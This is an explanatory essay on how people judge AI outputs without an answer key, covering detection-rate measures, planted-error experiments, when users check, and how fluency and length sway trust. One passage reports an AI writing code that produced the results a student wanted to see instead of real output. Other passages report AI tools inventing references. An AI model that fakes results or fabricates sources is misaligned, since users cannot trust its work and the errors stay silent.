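# How people decide whether an AI output is correct when they have no answer to compare it with

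## What it means to judge an answer without knowing the right one

People often use AI systems for one-off work such as summarising a document, drafting a letter, cleaning up a spreadsheet or answering a question about tax. These are ad hoc tasks, meaning they have no test set, answer key or established quality procedure. Developers measure a model by comparing its outputs with ground truth, a trusted correct answer to each question. Someone doing an ad hoc task has no ground truth but still has to decide whether to use the output. They base that decision on a check, which is anything a user does to find out whether an output is correct, from rereading it to redoing the work.

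Suppose a tenant receives a forty-page commercial lease and asks an AI system for a one-page summary. The summary gives the rent, the length of the term, a right to leave after three years and a duty to repair. The tenant can check these details only by reading the lease, which they wanted to avoid. That wish is fairly common, and one interviewee in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), an interview study with legal experts, liked AI summaries because they are easy for people who might otherwise avoid reading. Nobody has summarised this lease before, so there is no other summary to compare it with, and two competent solicitors would write different summaries, both acceptable.

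Some errors in the lease summary are much easier to find than others. If the summary cites clause 14 for the right to leave, the tenant can check clause 14. But if it omits a clause that makes the tenant pay for the roof, nothing in the summary shows that the clause is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A human reader of the lease summary faces the same difficulty.

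### The cost of checking and the cost of doing

Some answers take far less time and effort to check than to produce. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle may take an hour, but confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box takes a minute. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains for general readers the famous question of whether a computer can also solve all of them efficiently. Quotations are also quick to check, since anyone with the source can search it for the phrase. AI agents that search the web benefit from the same difference in effort. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a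 candidate answer to a hard search question and 18 to verify one.

For other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. To tell whether a summary of thirty research papers is fair, someone has to know the thirty papers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as checkers of solutions, found that for tasks such as factual recall a checker needs essentially the same knowledge as a solver. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why checking can even be harder. When many answers are acceptable, a writer needs to produce only one, but a judge must be able to tell a borderline good answer from a borderline bad one. Doctors seem to have met this problem in practice. A Dartmouth research team compared AI drafts of replies to patients with real replies, using 146,000 conversations from a rural health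 system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves.

If fully checking an AI's answer takes as much work as doing the task oneself, the user gains nothing from the AI. So people check only in part, and they sometimes reach the wrong verdict as a result.

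### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes, here with the counts for a user called Ben, who receives 100 answers of which 20 are wrong:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (80) | 72, correct acceptance | 8, false alarm |
| Wrong answer (20) | 8, missed error | 12, detected error |

Ben's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that he recognises as wrong, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. His false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that he rejects, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines accepting a wrong output as overreliance and rejecting a right one as underreliance. Some experimenters use a stricter definition. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance occurs only when a user first gives the right answer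 unaided and then switches to the AI's wrong one. This definition isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires a first answer, which the tenant with the lease never had.

If Anna accepts all of the same 100 answers, 80% of her decisions are correct, against Ben's 84%, even though she finds no errors. The percentage of correct decisions differs little between them because most of it reflects how good the AI is. The detection rate alone is no better as a measure, since a user who rejected every answer would score 100%.

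Signal detection theory deals with this by considering the two rates together. Psychologists use it wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory assumes that every output raises some amount of doubt in the user, and that wrong outputs raise more on average. The amounts of doubt for right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves, which are equally wide in the simplest version of the theory. The user rejects any output that raises more doubt than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The decision criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

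Both come from the two rates by way of a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives the point below which that proportion of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0; z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) about −1.28. For Ben:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

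c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ [0.25 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.51

A d′ of 0 would mean that Ben rejected right and wrong answers at the same rate, as someone tossing a coin would. His 1.53 is a real but imperfect ability to tell them apart. The positive c means that he leans towards accepting. (The sign depends on what a researcher counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts the acceptance of correct advice, and there a leaning to accept comes out negative.)

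A third user, Clara, shows why it is useful to separate discrimination from leaning. She discriminates as well as Ben but has no leaning either way, so her c is 0. She catches nearly 16 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects nearly 18 of the 80 right ones. She ends with 78% correct decisions, fewer than Anna, who checked nothing. Whether Clara's checking is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which models the checking of AI drafts in the same way, gives the rule for the best cut-off. The rule starts from the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, here 4 to 1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, a user should reject an answer only when a wrong answer would be at least four times as likely as a right one to arouse that much doubt. If a missed error matters four times as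 much as a false alarm, the threshold falls from four times as likely to equally likely, which is the cut-off Clara uses.

The formulas don't work for Anna, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, is to add one half to each count of rejections and one to each total. With so few wrong answers, this correction is rough. It gives Anna a d′ of about 0.5, even though she didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

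### Planted errors

Ben could not draw up his own table because he never learns which answers were wrong, but researchers can draw it up for him. They take outputs for which they know the right answer, put errors (called planted errors) into some of them, withhold the right answers from the participants, and record which outputs each participant accepts. Most of what we know about detection rates comes from experiments of this type.

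In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos on ten qualities. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these errors that a viewer could verify from the video alone. Participants disagreed with these altered scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so they were less sensitive than Ben and more willing to accept the AI's scores. They had watched and scored every video before seeing the AI's scores, which is much more than most users do.

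Researchers who plant errors can vary the error rate or the stated source of an error more cleanly than they could with the mistakes an AI happens to make. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of marked work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade, so any difference in how far teachers corrected it must come from the label. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, set an AI's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% for 577 participants and showed that people use it less after seeing more errors.

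The detection rates themselves generalize less well. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so the overall rate of 44% depends partly on which errors the researchers planted. Experimenters try to make the errors realistic. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that could plausibly arise when an AI misreads a task, and avoided obvious blunders. Goulas and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, to grade the same exercises and compared its mistakes with the ones they had planted. Peh and colleagues insert kinds of error that published studies find common in machine summaries. They use a separate program to do this because the AI refused to state falsehoods on request and sometimes revealed the deception. Litvak says that nobody knows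 how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so the detection rates cannot show how much of a system's success came simply from reporting many errors.

Participants' expectations also matter. Dong and colleagues told participants that "the assistant can be wrong", but not that anyone had tampered with it. Such a warning may well make people reject more answers, both right and wrong, which raises the detection rate without making them better at telling the two apart. People told to expect an accurate system can also miss its failures. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate, then lowered its reliability in steps from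 90% to zero. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing a decline. The researchers add that failures in a real clinic may be subtler, and that tiredness and time pressure would make them even harder to catch.

How common errors are also affects the share of them that people miss. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, but a user of a good current system may meet far fewer mistakes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. The share of targets missed rises from 10% to 30 or 40% when targets become rare, mainly because people require more evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report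 that students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when these made up a tenth of the images.

This effect may not carry over to people checking AI text. Several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss found it only when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and someone with a one-off task seldom learns that. But the students looking at blood cells got no such feedback during the main trials. The experimenters had told them how rare the cancerous cells were, and that seems to have been enough to produce the effect. A user who has come to expect an AI to be right is in a similar position, so experiments with many errors probably overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary use.

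Instead of planting errors, researchers can collect a model's own answers to questions with known solutions and ask people how confident they are in each. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) did this with models that are now outdated. The errors in such a study are real, but researchers can't choose them, and better models make fewer.

### When the reference answer is wrong

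All of these measurements depend on the researchers' own answers being right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from an expert in the field. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, had a final score of 49 out of 50, but at first it appeared to have failed several more problems. The team went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answer matched the corrected version every time. Two further problems left a convention open, so more than one answer was defensible, and the team widened the grading key.

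When the answer key wrongly marks a correct AI answer as an error, an experiment on checking misclassifies its participants. It counts those who accept the answer as overreliant and credits those who reject it with detecting an error. The better the AI, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may be errors in the key. Rechecking the cases where the expert and the AI disagree, as the physicists did, will not reveal a mistake that both the expert and the AI made.

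Asking more experts has limited value because they can all miss the same mistake. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' experiment placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. The reference scores came from a single researcher who had read both the AI's comments and the raters' scores. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four other reference scores, computed without the AI, and the raters' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores was almost the same. However, all four references were averages of scores from the same twelve raters, who had missed the DNA mistake.

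## When people check and which checks they choose

A detection rate matters only if someone decides to check in the first place. Checking takes time, and when the output is right, that time buys nothing but reassurance. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things: the chance p, as the user sees it, that the output is wrong; the chance d that the check finds an error if there is one; the loss L if an error gets through; and the cost c of the check. Someone who skips the check expects to lose p × L. Someone who makes it pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses an error, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

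p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI system prepares invoices, and each wrong invoice would cost the sender $200. Checking an invoice takes $4 worth of the sender's time and catches 60% of errors. If the sender thinks 5% of the invoices are wrong, a check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.60 × $200 = $6, so it is worth doing. At 2%, the expected saving is only $2.40, so it makes sense to skip the check. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%.

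So a small mistake about p can change whether a sensible person checks. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, a sender who believes the figure is 2% doesn't check and loses an average of $10 per invoice. A sender who checks loses an average of $8, including the cost of checking. The mistaken belief may also last a long time, because people who don't check find few errors and have little reason to revise their estimate.

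The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also makes the sender reject 10% of the correct invoices, and redoing each one costs $20, checking costs about $1.90 more on average and its benefit falls from $2 to $0.10.

People seldom do this calculation, but some reason in a similar way. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, to write about their experiences with ChatGPT. A quarter of the participants adjusted their checking to the likely consequences of an error. One respondent was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have serious effects, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Another trusted ChatGPT completely when it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This mixes up p and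 L, because an answer doesn't become more accurate when an error would matter less.

### What makes people check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers at work rather than relying on the reasons people remember in interviews and surveys. Each participant brought a task for which they already planned to use AI, such as finding literature, developing a research proposal or summarising a paper. They worked on it for 30 minutes over Zoom, sharing their screens and thinking aloud, and then answered questions for about 15 minutes. The team told them that the study was about information seeking and mentioned verification only afterwards, because an earlier mention might have made them check more. The team excluded programming, which it regards as fundamentally different from information seeking, and translation and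 creative writing, where judging the result is partly subjective. Most participants used ChatGPT-4o, so the errors they met are a poor guide to current systems, though the ways they decided whether to check have probably changed less.

The study identified seven factors in these decisions: the type of task, the importance of verification, its drawbacks and benefits, the apparent accuracy of the response, the trustworthiness of the AI, the apparent relevance of the response, and the consistency of the conversation.

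How participants checked depended on the task. Those looking for literature checked sources carefully, whereas two of those looking for ideas didn't check sources at all because they didn't care where an idea came from. Those who wanted instructions for a procedure generally waited to see whether the steps worked. Participants checked summaries selectively if they already knew the paper, and often accepted them if they didn't.

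These were all people who regard verification as part of their profession. Six of them postponed it until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. This can be efficient, since much of what people read never goes into their work and L is low until it does. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that researchers may never get around to checking, and that in the meantime a false claim may shape how they think about the topic.

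Participants also weighed more directly whether checking was worth the effort. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One of them decided it didn't matter that a response had named the wrong version of an AI model, but did check where a dataset came from, because understanding the dataset was the purpose of the task.

Every participant judged a response's accuracy by comparing it with what they already knew. They usually checked a response that contradicted their knowledge, and often accepted one that mentioned familiar authors or concepts. Some became suspicious of wording that the original authors would not have used, or of a bold claim with no reference. One noticed that the AI had merged two items from a list in the source. Neatly formatted references reassured some participants but worried others who had seen invented ones before.

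People who know little about a subject may check more or less than they otherwise would. One respondent in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they checked more when they knew less, but the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed often did the opposite. One admitted accepting plausible answers on unfamiliar topics. Another, new to a field, assumed that a method they had never heard of was useful without checking. The rule allows for both reactions. Someone who knows little has more reason to doubt their first impression, but checking takes them more effort and is less likely to find the error.

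#### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks, and collected 936 examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of them. That figure covers more than checking, because the study's definition of critical thinking also includes setting goals, refining prompts and adapting the output.

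Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do each task. Each additional point was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking, with the other measured factors held constant. For example, a 60% probability of reporting critical thinking would fall to 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the model included confidence in the AI for the particular task.

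These correlations don't show that confidence makes people careless. A person may be confident because the AI does that task well, in which case p really is low and skipping the check may be the right decision. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were correct, so they can't separate justified confidence from misplaced confidence. The reasons participants gave suggest there was some of both. Eighty-three mentioned trust in or reliance on the AI, and a few believed its information was always truthful. Fifty-five said the task was trivial, 58 had difficulty judging the output, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Another participant left verification to a different part of the team.

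Even one successful check can raise confidence. One participant in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, a researcher who had previously received inaccurate quotations from an AI, checked a quotation against the paper. Its two parts came from separate sentences in the same paragraph, and the participant accepted it as correct. They did not check the next two quotations or go back to the first. One success is weak evidence that the other quotations are correct. If an AI gets one quotation in five wrong, the first one a user checks will still be right 80% of the time.

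#### The illusion of relevance

An answer can also seem relevant simply because it repeats the question, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues call the "illusion of relevance". The AI's opening paragraph often paraphrased the participant's prompt, and the titles or descriptions of the sources seemed to fit it, but the later paragraphs or the sources themselves sometimes dealt with something else. One participant asked about a particular impairment and found it mentioned at the top of the response, but the results below were about blind people.

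When people restate a question in conversation, they usually show that they understood it and let the other person correct them. Visani Scozzi and colleagues argue that users expect the same from AI, where a restatement guarantees neither understanding nor a chance to correct a misunderstanding. One participant dealt with this by ignoring the first paragraph of every response.

Contradictions between responses sometimes led participants to realise that the AI was wrong. A participant looking for papers on storytelling in participatory design noticed that the second response didn't focus on storytelling. They first suspected their own prompt, which had used the word "narratives". They then reread the first response and saw that it mentioned storytelling, before realising that it had never suggested papers on the subject. Several participants looked for their own mistake like this before concluding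 that the AI was at fault, which slowed the check.

#### Gut feeling and giving up

Some people check only when an answer feels wrong. Several of Ryser and colleagues' respondents described relying on this kind of intuition, by which the researchers mean a fast judgement based on experience. The researchers recommend using it, especially when a proper check isn't feasible, but warn that it can create unjustified confidence. Intuition takes almost no effort, so under the rule it is worthwhile even if it catches few errors. But it is risky to use it to decide whether to make any other check, because an error that fits what users expect won't make them suspicious, and they won't go on to make the stronger check.

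If every useful check takes too much effort, a user can also stop giving the task to AI. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked as researchers, 35 of whom used AI. Twenty-two had stopped using it for particular tasks because it caused too much trouble, but still used it for others. One stopped asking it for research papers after it invented some, because they judged that sorting through the results would take at least as long as finding real papers.

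The students who kept using AI did a lot of work that nobody else saw. Viana and colleagues describe a cycle in which a user notices a risk after a failure, finds a way to reduce it, and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains. The cycle starts again when something else goes wrong. Thirty-three of the 36 justified their use by limiting it to certain kinds of task, often tedious ones where mistakes mattered little. Others said that their workload or their competitors left them no real choice.

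For one student, this happened when a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The student discovered that the AI had written a function that generated the results they wanted to see. They had already accepted the code, and afterwards they used AI as a last resort. Silent errors don't raise a user's estimate of p, because they give no visible sign of failure as the graph did.

### Which checks they use

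The researchers who took part in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study often left the AI tool to verify something. They looked for sources to support a claim, either by asking the AI or by using a search engine. Asking the AI failed for one participant working in a new research area, who tried three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format, along with the same two only partly relevant links.

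Participants who already had a reference checked that it existed by opening it or searching for its title. Some links led to missing or wrong pages, and one reference appeared neither on the linked page nor in Google Scholar. Visani Scozzi and colleagues count this as a failure of the strategy. The check did successfully expose an invented reference, but it left the participant without support for the claim.

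Participants also considered whether a source was authoritative, and rejected blogs and Wikipedia. The AI's answers often lacked details they needed, such as the publisher, so they looked up journals and authors elsewhere. One participant dismissed a paper in *Japanese Psychological Research* because the journal didn't sound highly ranked. Judging a source's authority helps people choose what to read, but it can't show whether the AI has described the source accurately.

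Participants had to compare the claim with the source itself. Many searched the document for the AI's wording, which works only when the AI has quoted the source exactly. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing until they removed the word "theory". Others forgot the exact phrase after leaving the chat, or were searching for an idea the AI had reworded. A failed search can easily lead people to conclude wrongly that the source doesn't support the claim.

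Another participant rejected an AI's correct description of a paper because it conflicted with a wrong label. The AI had called the paper a study, but Consensus, the research search service behind that AI tool, had mislabelled it as a systematic review. The participant trusted the label and discarded the paper because they didn't want systematic reviews. An outside source improves a check only if it is more reliable than the output on the point being checked.

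Participants made some checks within the conversation by asking narrower follow-up questions, and one found out this way whether a paper included a particular impairment. Another asked Copilot why it had called an example a deductive inference, got no clear answer, and turned to a paper they already knew. Several compared the response with their own prompt, which took a long time because the response's opening made the two seem to match. A few consulted a second AI and were reassured when it agreed. One of them didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic in an example, so they redid the calculation in a programming environment. Gemini had a built-in double-check function, but none of its users in the study tried it.

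In Lee and colleagues' survey, 125 of the 319 workers described judging outputs against clear requirements, such as whether the text followed their instructions or the code ran. Another 77 used more subjective standards, such as whether advice would work in practice. To verify information, 114 compared it with something outside the AI's answer, such as manuals, websites or their own expertise, while only 23 mentioned examining the sources the AI had cited. These figures come from free-text answers, so they include only the checks people thought to mention. In Viana and colleagues' interviews, 31 of the 36 participants also verified information outside the AI, and 12 compared different models.

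### What people say and what they do

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 56% of employees said they verified the accuracy of AI output always or most of the time before using it at work, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. The full survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The answers therefore predate the current models.

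In the same survey, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Ryser and colleagues write that 66% rely on outputs without verifying them, which makes it sound like a habit. The figure combines the 24% who said they had done so rarely with the 42% who said sometimes or more often. Someone who usually checks but occasionally forgets would be in both the 56% and the 66%.

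Other surveys give different figures because they cover different people and questions. Among Ryser and colleagues' respondents, 38% said they always verified information from ChatGPT, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, 37% did so sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a 2026 figure of 42% for people who use chatbots for news. Because this is a different group, the difference between 33% and 42% is not evidence that checking has increased.

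People probably overstate how often they check. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that respondents may give answers that make them look responsible. Ryser and colleagues found that some people who said they always verified ChatGPT's outputs also admitted to relying uncritically on its summaries. These people may have been answering honestly, because "verify" can mean anything from consulting an independent source to noticing that nothing looks odd, and people may not think a summary needs verifying.

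Direct observation also has gaps. Visani Scozzi and colleagues could see a participant open a paper, but they missed most quick decisions not to check, even though the participants were thinking aloud. A person who reads on may have compared the answer with their own knowledge or may not have considered its accuracy at all.

Chat records cover many more people but show only what they type. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude for signs that users were evaluating its answers. In conversations where Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context than in other conversations, although they gave more detailed instructions.

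The polished appearance of such outputs may discourage checking. But Anthropic also notes that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, and that users may test the result elsewhere. Testing elsewhere is a plausible explanation, since many of Viana and colleagues' participants checked outside the AI. Chat records probably miss much of the checking people do, while survey respondents probably report some checks they didn't do.

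How much people edit an output is an even less direct measure. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026. Workers reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including the 6% they left entirely unchanged. These figures are still self-reported, and a person who checks an output carefully and finds it correct has no reason to edit it, while another may rewrite the style and leave a false figure in place. Ryser and colleagues propose comparing survey answers with chat logs. Doing this for the same people would show more directly how far their claims differ from their behaviour, though it would still miss the checks they make outside the chat.

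## Judging an answer by how it reads

People form an impression of whether an answer is right as they read it, even if they aren't trying to check it. Some people don't check it in any other way. The impression depends on how well the answer fits what they already believe, how easy it is to read, how long and detailed it is, how certain it sounds and whether it gives reasons. AI answers usually combine several of these features, so it is hard to tell which ones people respond to.

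### Fit with what the reader knows

Plausibility is how well an output fits what the user already believes, and people judge it by comparing the output with their memory. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes one theory of how this works. A statement brings to mind related concepts and associations. The more of these a person has, and the better they fit together, the truer the statement seems.

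The tenant with the lease can check only part of the summary from memory. They would notice a wrong rent figure because they negotiated the rent, but they would accept either answer about who insures the windows because they have never thought about it. If the summary correctly says that they must hand the building back in better condition than they received it, they may think that line is a mistake.

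In an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged AI answers more accurately when they were familiar with the problem. The researchers showed high-school graduates AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. Among participants who saw only the answer, without reasons, 80% of verdicts were right when they said they knew the solution immediately. When they couldn't solve the problem, or thought they would need more time, about 47% were right, no better than chance. The 80% figure is probably based on few verdicts, since the researchers chose problems that most participants would not be able to solve.

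People also doubt correct answers that surprise them. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took questions from two children's books of strange facts and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. They then showed 308 US adults answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. When Theta gave an answer with no explanation or links, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. The resulting d′ is about −0.33, which is negative because participants doubted right answers more often than wrong ones.

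Kim and colleagues attribute this result to their choice of questions, so it doesn't show that people generally prefer wrong answers. But the same thing can happen whenever an AI system can correctly answer a question that its user can't. The better the system, the more likely a surprising answer is to be correct, so a user who keeps rejecting surprising answers will reject more correct answers for each error caught.

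Plausibility also explains why people catch some fabrications more easily than others. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an early experiment with GPT-3.5, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 untrained readers to rate the accuracy of genuine answers and of minor and major fabrications. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor fabrication was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, along with talk of a secret kept by space agencies. Readers recognised 29% of the minor fabrications and 53% of the major ones. Asked how they had spotted fabrications, 71% mentioned claims that nobody could verify, about 58% mentioned logical errors, and about 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the researchers had asked it to invent these errors, so the results are more about readers than about the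 model.

Half of the readers saw a notice with every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%, while ratings of the genuine answers stayed at 4.0 out of 5. This suggests that readers became somewhat better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, though they still missed about two thirds of the minor fabrications.

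### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text. Clear print or an earlier encounter with a statement can increase it. Psychologists think fluency can affect belief because readers feel this ease, usually without noticing its cause, and treat it as a sign of truth when they judge the statement. *Illusory implications*, a study of how passing exposure to ideas can create beliefs, discusses this account as an explanation for why people rate statements they have seen before as more true.

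The standard test of legibility comes from *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999). Reber and Schwarz had 229 students judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible ones more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of earlier studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than psychologists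 had thought.

Repetition has a stronger effect. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, they estimated it at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. The effect appears even in people with the relevant knowledge and in people paid for accuracy, though not reliably for extremely implausible statements.

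Ease may not explain all of this. Repetition also strengthens the links between concepts in memory, which could make a statement seem truer whether or not it became easier to read. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016), Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello taught people to associate ease with falsehood. People found this harder to learn when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. This suggests that repetition affects how true a statement seems in some way beyond making it easier to read.

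Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth is sometimes reasonable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that articulate prose used to take considerable education and editing, so it was some evidence of the writer's competence. AI systems produce equally polished prose with almost no effort, whether or not the content is true.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people write 80% of their sound reports well but only 40% of their unsound ones. If four reports in five are sound, the odds that a report is sound are 4 to 1. Good writing is twice as common among sound reports, so it raises those odds to 8 to 1. Now suppose that an AI system writes 99% of its right answers well and 99% of its wrong ones. Good writing is equally common in both, so it doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. A reader who still doubles them is applying a rule learned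 from human writing to a system it doesn't fit.

It is uncertain how often readers judge AI answers by their fluency, partly because fluency seems to work by contrast. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* reports that, in earlier work, fluent statements reliably seemed truer only when people saw them together with less fluent ones. Someone who reads ten smooth AI answers in a row may gain no extra confidence because the tenth is smooth. Fluency would matter more when they compare an AI answer with a clumsy forum post or a colleague's rough notes, and it could lead them to trust the wrong one.

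### Length and stated confidence

The most direct evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the study, 301 participants each read 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned internally to each answer, which participants couldn't see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

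The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78%, but readers' confidence, based on the models' normal explanations, scored only 59 or 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

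In a second experiment, the researchers had each model write explanations in three lengths and with three levels of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and the least confidence in answers with no reasons. At telling right answers from wrong ones, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference too small to mean much. In signal detection terms, longer explanations made people more willing to accept an answer but no more sensitive to errors.

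The model's stated certainty also strongly affected readers' confidence in an answer, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure", higher when it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it was "sure". In the longer versions, however, the instruction to sound unsure changed the reasoning as well as the tone. When asked about two carts that stick together after a collision, GPT-3.5 explained its doubt by suggesting that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. A reader could lose confidence in the answer because of the word "unsure" or because of the bad physics. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain only the answer and the level of certainty.

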